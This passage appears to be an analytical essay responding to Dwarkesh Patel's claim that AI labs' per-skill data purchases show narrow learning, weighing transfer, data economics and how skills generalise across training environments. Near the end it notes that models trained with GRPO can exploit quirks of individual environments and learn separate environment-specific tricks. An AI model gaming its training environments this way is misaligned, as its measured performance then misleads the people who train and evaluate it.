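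The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel sees laboratories' purchases of training data as a sign that models learn narrowly. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he points to job advertisements in which Surge AI and its competitor Mercor seek specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write market research. By his account, teaching each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning.

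Patel notes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Similarly, a model that had learned from legal work how to track constraints and recognise good work in general should need much less training in market research. He thinks the continuing demand for data on each skill suggests that models do still need that training, which would count against a broad reading of Surge AI's claim.

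However, a laboratory can have good reason to buy data for a skill even when other training already transfers to it. Suppose a model passes 30% of legal tasks, training on finance raises that to 45%, and adding legal data raises it to 60%. Half of the improvement came from transfer, but the laboratory would still want the legal data. Because purchases depend on what the next dataset adds, they provide little evidence of how much earlier datasets contributed.

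Patel explains that even a small addition can be worth buying because a laboratory trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A $10 million dataset that improves a billion sessions costs one cent per session. A person who needed that much teaching would never be worth training, but for a model the expense can pay off whether there is very little transfer or a great deal.

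The legal data also teaches things that nobody expects to transfer. A securities filing has required sections and terms that can't be learned from scheduling kitchen staff, so a model could carry all three skills in Surge AI's claim into law and still not know what a filing must contain. Of the three skills, quality standards fit Patel's examples best, because what counts as a polished Word file is largely convention.

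Surge AI benefits commercially from transfer only up to a point, because a laboratory could stop after buying one dataset if the benefits transferred completely. The company's separate benchmarks for law, tax, healthcare and finance suit a market where each profession needs its own data.

The reply to Patel is that a large collection of narrow tasks may produce general skills, even if no single environment a laboratory buys looks general. A model trained only in CoreCraft can rely on the quirks of one shop. Across hundreds of environments, those quirks help only occasionally, but checking the result helps almost everywhere, so the model could learn to do it as a general habit.

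Training in many environments doesn't guarantee this outcome, though. GRPO compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so a trick that works in one environment still earns a full advantage there, however many other environments the model trains in. A large model can usually identify the environment from the tools and the prompt, and it has enough capacity to learn separate habits for each.

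Laboratories could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how much data a model needs to learn each new skill. If a model needs 1,000 tasks to reach a given level in its first profession and still needs about 1,000 in its twentieth, which is equally difficult, little has transferred. If it needs only 100, training on many professions has probably helped, provided the laboratory started both tests from comparable base models. Surge AI's runs don't allow this comparison because they began with models that already had broad training.
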